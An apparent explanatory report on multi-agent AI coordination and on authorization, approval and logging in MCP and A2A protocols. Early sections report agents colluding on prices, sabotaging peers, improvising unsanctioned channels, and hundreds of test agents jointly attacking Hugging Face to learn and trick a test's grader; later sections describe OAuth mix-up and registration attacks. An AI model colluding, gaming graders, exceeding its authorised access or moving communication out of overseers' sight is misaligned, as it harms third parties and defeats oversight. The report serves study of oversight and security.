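Cutting the links between agents does not prevent this kind of failure and may make it worse. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on how to share a limited resource, though they would have to be willing to cooperate. A channel that helps a planted instruction spread could therefore also prevent a stampede. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments because they will have different tasks and histories and come from different companies.

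### Coordination that nobody intended

When sellers offer identical goods, economists expect them to undercut each other until the price is close to cost. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell identical goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct channels, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. A ban on private messages would not have prevented the price matching, and a market would be hard to run without public prices.

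Unplanned contact can also turn into conflict. Anthropic asked three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended when one agent locked the others out or never reached a settlement.

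#### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI describes an incident in its July 2026 tests as the first known case of a group of agents attacking others without authorisation. The company was running ExploitGym, which tests whether models can exploit software weaknesses, on tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages.

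Between 8 and 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program that scored the test worked, so that they could trick it. They divided the work among themselves, and one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the others.

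Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers.

That 90% does not describe agents in general. The 1,200 agents on the board were at most about 6% of those OpenAI had launched, and Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 22% that no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks therefore explain much of who was on the board. The board itself better explains what the agents did next, since they shared credentials and techniques there and cited each other's participation as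 a reason to continue.

Coordination may also have made the agents more capable. METR judges that the group reached some milestones that even a long-running single agent probably could not have. In an Anthropic experiment, however, 45 cooperating agents searching software for security flaws found about as many per unit of computation as agents working alone on the same parts of the code. But the two methods found mostly different flaws, with only 12 in common.

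The test conditions were also unusual, because OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure what the models could do. When it later restored the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, an unreleased research model accounted for most of the activity and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%.

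METR's account is limited because OpenAI could remove non-public information from it and the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. The agreed scope also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and any events before 26 June or after 13 July.

#### Whether an official channel would have helped

These agents coordinated without A2A or any other official protocol. In another case reported by Anderson, instances of Claude Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate tests at the UK's AI Security Institute. Restricting agent protocols would not have prevented either case.

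One might argue that agents should have an official channel because people can watch it more easily than an improvised one. An official channel has a known location and a fixed format, and its messages can include the sender's identity. If agents have no legitimate reason to communicate elsewhere, any other traffic between them is suspicious.

The Hugging Face incident only partly supports this argument, because OpenAI's staff had seen agents using improvised message boards well before the attack. An internal team noticed one around 26 May. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert linked unusual activity to ExploitGym agents that were using an internal system as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the board or what the communication meant.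 The company detected suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. An official channel would have had the same weakness if nobody had been responsible for acting on what it showed.

Agents may also keep using other channels after they get an official one. OpenAI trains its models to work together through a collaboration tool, and it found that some had learned during training to improvise channels when the tool was switched off. It believes this came from training with the tool, where cooperating with other agents helped. Teaching agents to use an official channel may have made them more inclined to look for unofficial ones.

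Watching the agents looks more promising than watching one channel. OpenAI says that its current monitoring system, which reads agents' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI is judging its own system in hindsight, but such a system can detect an agent planning to leave a message anywhere. Watching an official channel still helps catch ordinary errors and planted instructions that pass between agents that aren't trying to hide anything.

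### What protocols offer for group decisions

Companies also want groups of agents to make decisions together, such as whether a new system meets security rules. In *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, Kang and Diponegoro (2026) checked five protocols for six functions they consider necessary for such group decisions. The protocols are MCP, A2A, ANP, ACP (IBM's Agent Communication Protocol) and ERC-8004, a draft standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on the Ethereum blockchain. "Partial" means that a specification covers some of a function's requirements.

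| Function | MCP | A2A | ACP | ANP | ERC-8004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership: admitting and removing agents, assigning roles | Absent | Partial | Partial | Absent | Partial |
| Deliberation: structured argument and challenge | Absent | Absent | Partial | Absent | Absent |
| Voting: combining positions under set rules | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Dissent: keeping minority views in the result | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
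| Human escalation: rules for referring a decision to a person | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Audit: tamper-evident records of the decision | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial |
| Score out of 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

No protocol fully supports any of the functions. Each function is worth two points for full support and one for partial support, and the highest score is 2 out of 12.

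Some entries are already out of date or open to dispute. Kang and Diponegoro examined the November 2025 version of MCP, and MCP's only point, for audit, depends partly on sessions, which the July 2026 revision removed. ACP had already merged into A2A. MCP scores nothing for human escalation because it has no rule about which decisions must go to a person, but a server can pause a call to ask the user a question, so a more lenient reader might score it as partial.

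Kang and Diponegoro accept that developers can build these functions on top of a protocol. A2A could carry a vote as an ordinary message, but the protocol would not check whether the voter was entitled to vote or whether enough agents had taken part. They argue that common rules would spare each developer from inventing their own and let tools from different companies work together. A2A allows extensions that could add such rules, but Kang and Diponegoro had found none for governance by June 2026.

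In an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, a system of explicit rules reduced collusion among agents from 50% to 5.6%. This is good evidence that rules for groups of agents can work, but it does not show that the rules belong in a protocol.

The case for putting voting in an interoperability standard is weak. Email has no voting rules, yet organisations that use it hold votes under their own rules. Votes by agents also mean less than votes by people. If five agents are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. If all five run on the same model and make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single agent. And where each agent has a vote, an operator can win by starting more copies. A standard voting procedure could lead people to give such results more authority than they deserve.

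The case for preserving dissent is stronger. In Anthropic's experiment with shared and private facts, groups made errors because they gave the decisive facts too little weight in discussion, and a reviewer who could see the minority view might have caught the error. But a company can require its agents to attach minority views to a decision without any change to MCP or A2A.

A company that runs an agent can decide which of the agent's choices to escalate to a person for approval, but this is harder to leave to each company when agents from different companies deal with each other. For example, an airline's agent that receives a request to spend 40 euros on a new ticket cannot tell whether a person approved it unless both sides express approval in the same form.

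## Identity, permission and human approval

Suppose the user now asks the assistant that found the plumber's March invoice to pay the 480 euros, and the bank offers an MCP server with a payment tool. The bank needs to know which program is calling, which customer it acts for and what that customer has allowed. MCP uses OAuth for this, a standard that lets people give one app access to their account with another. OAuth gives the assistant an access token, a credential with stated limits, so the user never has to give it the bank password.

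### One payment from start to finish

Four parties take part. The user owns the account, the assistant's MCP client requests access to it, and the bank's MCP server offers the payment tool. An authorization server, which the bank may run itself or rent from an identity company, logs the user in and issues the token. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) compares the authorization server to a passport office and the MCP server to a bouncer who inspects the passports.

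The assistant has never contacted this bank, so its first request carries no token. The server rejects the request with error 401 and points to a file that lists the authorization servers it accepts. The rejection should also name the scope the request needs, here `payments:write`. The assistant reads the file, then fetches a second one that describes the authorization server's addresses and features.

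Next, the client opens the bank's login page in the user's browser. The link contains the client's identifier, the scope, the MCP server the token is for, and the address the browser should return to afterwards. It also contains the hash of a random secret the client has just generated. The user logs in and sees a page where they can choose whether to let the assistant make payments.

If the user agrees, the browser returns to the assistant with a one-time code. The client sends the code and the random secret to the authorization server, and receives a token only if the secret matches the earlier hash. Someone who intercepts the code but lacks the secret cannot use it. This technique is called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange).

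MCP does not prescribe the token's format. Many authorization servers issue a signed text with named fields, which might look like this:

```
{ "iss": "https://login.bank.example",
  "aud": "https://mcp.bank.example",
  "sub": "customer-4821",
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/client.json",
  "scope": "payments:write",
  "exp": 1786359600 }
```

The fields give the issuer, the server that should accept the token (its audience), the customer, the assistant, the permission and the expiry time, here 11:00 UTC on 10 August 2026. They do not include the plumber, the invoice number or the 480 euros.

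The client attaches the token to every request. The server has to check that the token is valid, has not expired, is meant for this server and has a scope that covers the tool. If the token only allows reading balances, the server should return error 403 and name the missing scope. The client can then send the user back to the consent page for a wider token, a process the specification calls step-up authorization.

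Before paying, the server can pause the call and prompt the user to confirm the amount and account. The user can later withdraw the assistant's access, though this may not take effect immediately.

### What the July 2026 rules require

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional, so its requirements apply only where a developer has chosen to use it. Local servers should not follow these rules and should instead take their credentials from the environment in which they run. The table separates the requirements from the recommendations for remote servers that use authorization.

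| Matter | Required | Recommended or left open |
|---|---|---|
| Service the token is for | Client names the MCP server in its requests; server rejects tokens meant for others | Some authorization servers may ignore the name |
| Issuer | Client checks the issuer's name if the login response contains it | Authorization servers should include the name |
| Intercepted codes | Client uses PKCE, and stops if the authorization server does not advertise it | – |
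| Identity of the client | Client obtains an identifier before the login starts | Which of three methods to use |
| Breadth of permission | Client treats the scopes in the server's refusal as the ones the request needs | Client should request only the scopes it needs |
| Lifetime of tokens | Authorization server replaces the refresh tokens of apps that cannot keep a secret | Access tokens should expire soon |
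| Human refusal | Clients that support confirmation requests offer "decline" and "cancel" | A person should be able to refuse any tool call |
| Withdrawal of access | No rule | Left to the authorization server |

The rule on audience matters most when many services share one authorization server, as a company's canteen and payroll might. An attacker who takes over the canteen's MCP server can collect the tokens that employees' assistants send there and present them to the payroll server. A payroll server that checks the audience will refuse them. For the same reason, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids an MCP server from forwarding a client's token to another service. The MCP server must obtain a separate token for that service.

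The issuer check has been stricter since July. A client may use several authorization servers, and an attacker may run one of them. In a mix-up attack, the attacker tricks the client into treating a code from a bank's server as one from the attacker's server, so the client sends the attacker both the code and the PKCE secret. To prevent this, the client must now record the expected issuer before it opens the browser and compare it with the issuer named in the response, character by character, so that even an extra slash at the end counts as a mismatch.

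If the authorization server neither includes its name nor announces that it will, the client goes ahead without the check. The protection so far depends on authorization servers following a recommendation that, according to the specification, is expected to become a requirement later. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that companies have used all of these ideas with OAuth for years. That makes them easier to adopt, but it also means they solve problems OAuth already had, most of which concern who holds a token rather than what an agent does with it.

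### How a server recognises an unfamiliar client

Traditionally, a developer who wanted an app to use a bank's service registered the app with the bank in advance. This does not suit MCP, where an assistant may connect to servers its developer has never heard of. MCP therefore adopted Dynamic Client Registration (DCR) in March 2025. A program sends the authorization server its name and return address and immediately receives an identifier. Unless the authorization server adds its own checks, anyone can register under any name.

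In November 2025, MCP made Client ID Metadata Documents its preferred method of client registration. The program's identifier is a web address, such as `https://assistant.example/client.json`, and the file at that address gives the program's name and permitted return addresses. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) requires the authorization server to check that the identifier in the file matches the file's address, and that the file lists the return address in the login request. Only someone who controls `assistant.example` can publish a file there. The Model Context Protocol project's original proposal bases trust in a client on its domain. A cautious bank can choose to accept only domains it has reviewed.

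A fraudster can still publish a valid file at an address similar to a well-known assistant's and give the program that assistant's name. The authorization server has to show the user the host name of the return address, but this helps only if the user reads it. Desktop programs are harder to identify because their return address is usually the user's own machine, where another program can pose as the assistant. The specification states that the new method cannot prevent this by itself and recommends an extra warning. Dissanayaka adds that the method identifies the client but does not authenticate a particular running agent.

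The July revision formally deprecated DCR. Under the deprecation schedule of the Model Context Protocol (2026), the maintainers can remove DCR in the first revision they publish on or after 28 July 2027.

### The registration flaw in 115 of 119 servers

Bucknall and colleagues support their account of this change by citing a finding that 96.6% of tested servers had a flaw in DCR. They describe the sample as real remote servers that implement authorization, but it included only those that supported DCR.

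Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found 28,715 candidate servers through two search engines that index internet-connected machines. Of these, 7,973 responded to an opening message as MCP servers do. Just over 40% of those 7,973 offered their tools without any authentication, 29% relied on fixed keys, and 30% (2,428 servers) used OAuth. Most of the unauthenticated servers that the researchers inspected were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 internal customer records.

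Of the OAuth servers, 1,118 advertised dynamic client registration (DCR). The researchers excluded the others because registering with each by hand would have taken too long. They then removed duplicates, servers that failed or required no login, and servers behind company access controls, which left 119. They connected a coding assistant to these servers, recorded the login traffic, sent altered requests and confirmed each flaw by hand. They did not take over anyone's account.

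Of the 119 servers, 115 (96.6%) had at least one registration flaw. On 114 of them, an anonymous program could register any return address. An attacker can register their own address and send a customer a login link containing the resulting identifier. The link opens the genuine login page. If the customer logs in and agrees, the browser sends the one-time code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the attacker started the login and knows the secret.

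The 119 servers are about 5% of the OAuth servers in the study, and the result does not extend to servers that register clients in advance or sit inside company networks. The result reflects the design of Dynamic Client Registration (DCR), which exists to let unknown clients register, as much as it reflects developers' mistakes. With Client ID Metadata Documents, an attacker could still publish a file containing their own return address, but the consent page would have to show the attacker's host name.

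Two of the study's other findings will therefore still matter after DCR is gone. The consent pages of 72 servers (60.5%) did not show the return address, which is the user's best clue that something is wrong, and 81 servers (68.1%) let a client weaken or skip PKCE. In an earlier study that Zhou and colleagues cite, the same PKCE weakness appeared in 43% of ordinary OAuth providers that supported PKCE. One likely reason for these flaws is that authorization is hard to build. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project reports that it takes most of developers' integration time, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that many developers built only the minimum needed to connect.

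### When the employer gives permission

If each employee consents to each server separately, a company with 2,000 employees and 30 MCP servers could have 60,000 consent screens, and an employee could approve a server the company distrusts. The optional extension Enterprise-Managed Authorization replaces these screens with a company rule.

The employee logs in to the assistant through the company's identity provider, which already handles staff logins. When the assistant needs to use a server, it requests a signed statement from the identity provider that this employee may use that server. The provider applies the company's policy, which might allow only the accounts department to reach the payment server. The assistant presents the statement to the payment server's authorization server and receives an access token.

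This gives the company one place to revoke a departing employee's access, although tokens that the employee's assistant already holds may work until they expire. It also lets the employer, rather than the employee, decide what the assistant can reach. That is reasonable for the company's bank account, but less so if the assistant also handles the employee's private mail. The policy controls who can use the payment server, but it does not check whether a particular payment is correct.

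### What a scope leaves out

A scope is a label whose meaning each server defines. MCP lets a server choose the required scope based on the details of a request, so a bank can partly limit amounts. For example, it could require `payments:large` for any payment over 1,000 euros. But there is no common vocabulary for amounts or payees, so an assistant that works with ten banks may have to handle ten different systems.

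An error can occur even when every server enforces its scopes correctly. Suppose the plumber's invoice for 480 euros went unpaid, and in April the plumber sent a reminder for 495 euros, including a 15-euro late fee. The user says, "Pay what I owe the plumber."

| What the assistant does | Scope the server checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Searches the mailbox | `mail:read` | Finds the invoice and the reminder, and takes them for two bills |
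| Pays the invoice | `payments:write` | 480 euros leave the account |
| Pays the reminder | `payments:write` | 495 euros leave the account |

The user owed 495 euros and has paid 975. Both tokens were valid, and each call was within its scope. No attacker was involved.

A limit of 500 euros per payment would have allowed both payments, but a total limit of 500 euros would have stopped the second, as would a permission for one invoice number if the bank compared the numbers. The mistake came from a combination of actions that neither server could observe, because the bank had no access to the mailbox and the mail provider had no record of the payments. Only the assistant's host application had access to both, so it has to enforce any rule about combinations of actions.

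Dissanayaka notes that OAuth records consent once, when the user grants access, but the agent may act on that consent hundreds of calls later. Permissions also tend to accumulate. Under the specification, a client that needs a new scope should request its earlier scopes again at the same time, so that it keeps them. An assistant that starts by reading balances and later needs to make a payment will normally end up with a token for both, even if it never makes another payment.

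#### Limits that disappear in a chain of agents

Suppose the user sets a total limit of 500 euros and the assistant passes the month's bills to a bookkeeping agent, which divides them among four payment agents. If each of the four receives permission to spend up to 500 euros, together they can spend

4 × 500 = 2,000 euros

while each stays within its own limit.

MCP's ban on forwarding tokens does not solve this. It prevents a server from reusing a customer's credential elsewhere, but the new token for the next service carries the original limits only if someone copies them into it. According to Zhou and colleagues, the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, lists repeated delegation and narrowing permissions among the unsolved problems of agent authorization. They also cite a study by Huang and colleagues in which MCP servers commonly reused a stored authorization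 regardless of which caller made the next request.

### Proposals for narrower permission

Part of the remedy already exists as a standard. In 2023 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes most of the internet's technical standards, approved an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests. It lets a client request a permission with separate fields for details such as the amount, currency and payee. The user could then approve "495 euros to this plumber" instead of "make payments". The bank would have to support and enforce these fields. MCP's July rules do not include the extension among the standards they build on.

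*Token exchange*, an IETF standard since 2020, lets a service that has received a token present it to an authorization server and get a new one for the next service in a chain. The new token can carry fewer permissions, and it can name both the customer and the agent acting for the customer. It can also list earlier agents in the chain, but under the standard, servers must ignore those earlier agents when deciding whether to allow access. MCP's core rules do not require token exchange, but Enterprise-Managed Authorization uses it to obtain the identity provider's statement. Token exchange needs an authorization server that both services trust, which is easier to arrange within one company than between an airline and a stranger's assistant.

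Other tokens can be narrowed by whoever holds them. Birgisson and colleagues at Google described one kind, the macaroon, in 2014. The bank issues a token with a signature *s*₀, and each holder can add a limit by computing a new signature from the old one:

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "at most 500 euros")

*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "only to the plumber")

HMAC is a function that turns a key and a text into a fingerprint and is practically impossible to reverse. The assistant passes on *s*₁ and the list of limits but keeps *s*₀. The next agent can add a limit by computing *s*₂, but it would need *s*₀ to remove the first limit. The bank recomputes the whole chain to check the signature, and it also checks every limit. Some online services use macaroons, and MCP leaves the choice of token format open. Macaroons would still not stop the four payment agents, because each copy of the token would allow up to 500 euros.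 A total limit works only if the bank counts all payments made under the original token.

Signed payment mandates, such as those in Google's Agent Payments Protocol, are evidence of what the user agreed to. As first published, the protocol allowed a mandate to approve an exact purchase or to set conditions in advance, such as a maximum price. The seller and the payment company can check the signature without having to trust the assistant. An airline's agent could use such a mandate to confirm that a person had approved the 40 euros for a new ticket. The protocol is public and separate from MCP's authorization rules. It was designed for shopping, so a transfer to a plumber would need a mandate that refers to an invoice.

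Agent identifiers would help establish which agent acted. The `client_id` in the bank's token identifies a product that may have a million users. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues proposed giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Others could use it to look up information about the system, including its safety certifications and whom to contact to shut it down. This remains a research proposal. An identifier that stays the same across services would also let those services combine their records about the user, so it would need to change often or be readable only by investigators. Zhou and colleagues mention a related proposal by South and colleagues to add agent credentials to OAuth and record each delegation.

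The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), NIST's cybersecurity centre wants to explore how existing identity standards could apply to agents, and the work may lead to a demonstration project. The centre accepted comments until 2 April 2026. A concept paper comes well before a standard and is not binding.

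### Asking the user during a call

A confirmation request can show the user what the token leaves out. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) describes two forms of elicitation, MCP's term for a server's question to the user. In form mode, the assistant displays the bank's question, such as "Pay 495 euros to this account?", and returns the answer. In URL mode, the assistant offers a link to the bank's website, where the user deals with the bank directly.

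The response can be "accept", "decline" or "cancel", where "cancel" means the user closed the window without choosing. The client must make clear which server sent the request. In form mode, it must let the user review and change the answers before sending them. In URL mode, it must show the site's domain and get consent before opening the link.

The bank cannot tell whether a person gave the form answer it receives from the client. A faulty or malicious client could return "accept" without showing the user anything. URL mode is safer because the bank can log the user in on its own page and record the approval there. The client's "accept" then only means that the user agreed to open the link, and the bank has to check whether the user completed the approval. The specification requires URL mode for passwords and payment credentials, but a bank may use a form for a yes-or-no question about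 a payment.

A server may also set a default answer for any form field, and clients that support defaults should display it, so a box marked "I confirm this payment" could already be ticked. Clients do not have to support elicitation. If an assistant doesn't, the bank must either refuse the payment or make it without asking.

#### How often people read what they approve

Most of the evidence on attention to permission requests comes from older technology. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt and colleagues studied the screens that people saw before installing a phone app, which listed what the app could access. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions during an installation, and 3% of online survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

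There are figures on how often users approve AI agents' permission requests, but few on whether users read them first. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its permission requests. Careful users would have approved the same share if 93% of the requests were sensible, so this figure does not show that users approved without reading. An experiment could test this by inserting some requests that no attentive user should accept and counting how many people accept them.

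Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people are less likely to approve actions one at a time as they gain experience with Claude Code. New users auto-approved all of its actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to watch the work and step in when something looks wrong. This approach suits coding better than bank transfers, because a programmer can usually restore the code.

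#### Labels that a client cannot trust

If assistants asked for approval only before important actions, users would have fewer requests to read. MCP servers can label a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or in contact with outside systems. An assistant could then check a balance without asking but stop for confirmation before a payment. If a tool has no labels, clients should assume that it is destructive, unsafe to repeat, and in contact with outside systems, but clients vary in how strictly they do this, according to a March post by the Model Context Protocol project (2026).

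The server's developer writes the labels, and nothing in the protocol makes a tool behave as its label says. A malicious server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. When the maintainers discussed the original proposal, MCP co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a label it could not trust. The maintainers decided to call every label a hint, which clients must distrust unless it comes from a trusted server. According to the same post, most clients trust any server that has been installed, so they treat a stranger's server like the company's own.

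The post recommends sandboxes and network controls where a guarantee is necessary. About 17% of users of GitHub's MCP server have enabled its read-only mode. Even an accurate label describes only one tool. The mailbox search in the plumber example was read-only but still led to the second payment.

### Cancelling a task and withdrawing access

If the user notices the second payment while the bank is still processing it, the assistant can send a cancellation request, provided both sides support the Tasks extension. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes cancellation as cooperative, which means the server acknowledges the request but does not have to stop. A cancelled task may still end as "completed", so a "stop" button in an assistant cannot guarantee that the task will stop. This is reasonable because a bank cannot recall a transfer that has already reached another bank, and stopping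 halfway through a change to a database can do more damage than finishing it.

Cancelling a task does not revoke the token. To prevent further payments, the user has to revoke the assistant's access, usually on the bank's settings page. OAuth has had a standard for revoking tokens since 2013, but MCP's July rules do not require it. In May, the NSA criticised the previous version of the rules for leaving revocation unspecified.

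Revocation may also take effect late. Many servers check only a token's signature and expiry time, not whether the authorization server has revoked it. Suppose the user revokes access at 10:10 and the token in the example expires at 11:00. An agent that makes one payment every ten seconds could make 300 more in those 50 minutes. With five-minute tokens, it could make at most 30. A server that checks every token with the authorization server can refuse the next payment, but this adds a request to each call.

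Short-lived access tokens would interrupt long tasks, so a client may also receive a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens while the user is away. Tabata expects agents to make this more common, because they often keep working long after the user's last instruction. Revocation has to cover the refresh token too, or the assistant can obtain a new access token when the old one expires.

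Access can also persist further along a chain of services. If the assistant reaches the bank through a bookkeeping service's MCP server, that server holds its own token for the bank and does not share it with the assistant, as the specification requires. If the user then disconnects the assistant from the bookkeeping service, the service still has access to the bank. The user has to know about that access and revoke it separately at the bank.

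## Logging and tracing what agents did

After the assistant pays the plumber twice, the user will want to know what went wrong and who should fix it. The mail provider and the bank each recorded only their own part, and neither has the user's instruction. To reconstruct the mistake, someone has to combine records from different companies. The software engineer Duraphe writes in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* that most companies assume they could find out what an agent did and who authorised it, but don't check until an incident forces them to.

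### Diagnostic messages, traces and audit logs

People use the word "log" for several kinds of record. One is the diagnostic message, which helps a developer find a fault. If the bank's server cannot reach its database, it writes "connection failed" with the time and the name of the machine. Once the developer has fixed the fault, nobody needs the message.

A trace follows one request through several systems. Each system records its own part of the work, called a span, and all the spans share an identifier. Engineers mostly use traces to find slow or failing steps, so many companies keep only a sample to save money. If a company keeps a random 5% of its traces, there is a 95% chance that it did not keep the trace of a particular double payment.

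An audit log records who did what, when and under whose authority. It has to include every action of the kind it covers, successful ones too, and it has to last until a dispute is over. It should also reveal any later changes to its entries.

The table lists what an investigator would need to know about the second payment, and how much of it reaches the bank through MCP.

| Field | Example | What the bank's MCP server receives |
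|---|---|---|
| Person | customer-4821 | The customer's identifier, through the access token |
| Agent | The user's assistant, version 3.2 | The product's identifier, through the token; a name and version that the client may leave out |
| Model version | The model that chose the tool | Nothing |
| Tool | `send_payment` | The tool's name |
| Arguments | 495 euros, the plumber's account | All of them |
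| Result | Payment accepted | The server produces it |
| Permission used | `payments:write` | The token's scope |
| Approval | User accepted at 10:02 | The client's answer, if the server asked |
| Time | 10:02:14 | No time field, so the server uses its own clock |
| Parent request | "Pay what I owe the plumber" | A trace identifier at most |

The bank could keep most of these fields, but MCP does not require it to keep any. The protocol's tools chapter recommends that clients log tool use for auditing but does not list what to record. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) also warns that clients report their own names and versions, which the protocol does not verify. The missing model version matters because a company can switch its assistant to a new model without changing the assistant's name.

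### What MCP retired in July 2026

MCP's Logging feature carried diagnostic messages from a server to a client. Each message had one of eight severity levels, from "debug" to "emergency", and could include details such as the database that had failed. The feature was never an audit log, so the protocol did not lose one when the July 2026 revision deprecated it.

Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026) allows a server to send log messages only if the client asks for them, and the server may still send none. The client may store the messages or ignore them. They must not contain credentials or personal information, so a message naming the customer whose money had moved would have broken this rule.

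Clients can no longer set the severity level of log messages with a separate request, `logging/setLevel`, because the protocol no longer has servers rely on earlier requests. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a client that wants log messages must now state the level in every request. The rest of the logging feature still works, and Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) lists the first revision on or after 28 July 2027 as the earliest that could remove it.

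Van Gent (2026), in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, argued that mature tools already handled logging better and that the logging feature added work for everyone who built a client or server. Van Gent judged its security implications minimal, which is fair for diagnostic messages. Local servers should now write these messages to standard error, the text channel programs normally use to report problems. For structured records, the specification points to OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard and set of tools for recording what software does.

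Park (2026), in *Introducing MCP 7-28 for AI Application Developers*, says the change does not mean "stop logging" and advises operators of remote servers to keep request logs, audit logs and trace identifiers. The specification does not require them to do so. The change may also leave users of remote servers with less information. Servers sent the old messages to the client, whereas the server's operator decides where OpenTelemetry data goes and need not share it.

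### Following a request with OpenTelemetry

The July specification reserves three names in a request's `_meta` field for tracing. The most important is `traceparent`, and the specification gives this example of its value:

`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

The first two digits are the format's version. The long string after them identifies the whole trace, the shorter one identifies the caller's span, and the last two digits indicate that the caller may have recorded the trace.

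Suppose the assistant starts a trace when the user says, "Pay what I owe the plumber." It attaches the trace's identifier to the mailbox search and both payments. The mail provider and the bank each store the identifier with their own spans. An investigator with access to both sets of records can search for the identifier and find one instruction, one search and two payments. Without the identifier, the investigator would have to match the events by time and guess that they belonged together.

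Common names make it possible to trace agents' actions across products. The Model Context Protocol project warned in its original proposal that traces would break if one software development kit wrote `traceparent` and another added a prefix to it. Many companies also use OpenTelemetry for their other software, so an agent's call can appear in the same trace as the database query it caused.

Every step remains optional, however. The specification only fixes the identifier's format for clients that choose to send it, although a DZone tutorial describes sending it as a requirement. Langfuse, which makes software for collecting traces, says that MCP clients and servers produce separate traces by default and that developers have to pass the identifier along to join them. Kludex (2026) proposed tracing for MCP's Python kit that records nothing until a developer configures OpenTelemetry. The Ruby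 kit passes the identifier through unchanged, and the developer has to connect it to a tracing system (Model Context Protocol, *Server Context*).

The names of the fields inside a span are not settled either. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* is marked "Development". Greptime (2026) reported in May that the MCP conventions had the same status, and that all five releases from 1.37 to 1.41 had changed the generative AI conventions. A company that searches old traces by field name may therefore miss some.

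Even a complete trace is weak evidence that a user authorized the actions it records. The caller supplies the trace identifier, so a malicious client could copy one from another user's request and make its own calls look like part of that user's work. The `traceparent` value doesn't identify the user or include what the user had allowed.

### Tracing between agents

This problem is harder in A2A, because agents cannot see each other's internal workings. If the airline's rebooking agent charges 400 euros instead of 40, the user's assistant cannot find out by itself which step went wrong.

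The A2A project's samples include a traceability extension for this. The calling agent asks for it in a header, and the other agent can return a list of steps with their timing, errors, cost and number of tokens (the units in which models process text). According to Aion's documentation, A2A agents list the extensions they support on their agent cards, and clients opt in with each request. The airline's agent therefore has to offer the extension before the assistant can use it, and the airline decides which steps to report.

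Aion has also published its own extension, which has a different identifier and can carry trace fields in a request's metadata. The security organisation OWASP has a third, for security and observability. If the assistant supports only one of these extensions and the airline supports only another, they have no shared trace, even though both advertise traceability.

### Drafts of a common audit record

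*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) starts from a similar case. A user asks for a cheap flight, and the request passes from the user's agent to a booking agency's agent and then to an airline's. The user ends up with a business-class ticket that they cannot cancel. To claim a refund, the user has to find out which of the three agents made the mistake.

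They propose four types of record. Interaction records contain what the user asked for and approved. Action records describe a tool call or similar event at the place where it took effect. Delegation records show which authority one agent passed to another, and authorization transition records show when a permission began, changed or ended. With some names changed to fit the plumber's payment, and slightly shortened, their example of an action record looks like this:

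```
{ "event_id": "act-456",
  "trace_id": "trace-abc",
  "parent_id": "int-001",
  "timestamp": "2026-08-10T10:02:14Z",
  "actor": { "type": "agent", "id": "assistant-42" },
  "on_behalf_of": { "type": "user", "id": "customer-4821" },
  "action": { "target": "mcp.bank.example",
              "operation": "send_payment" },
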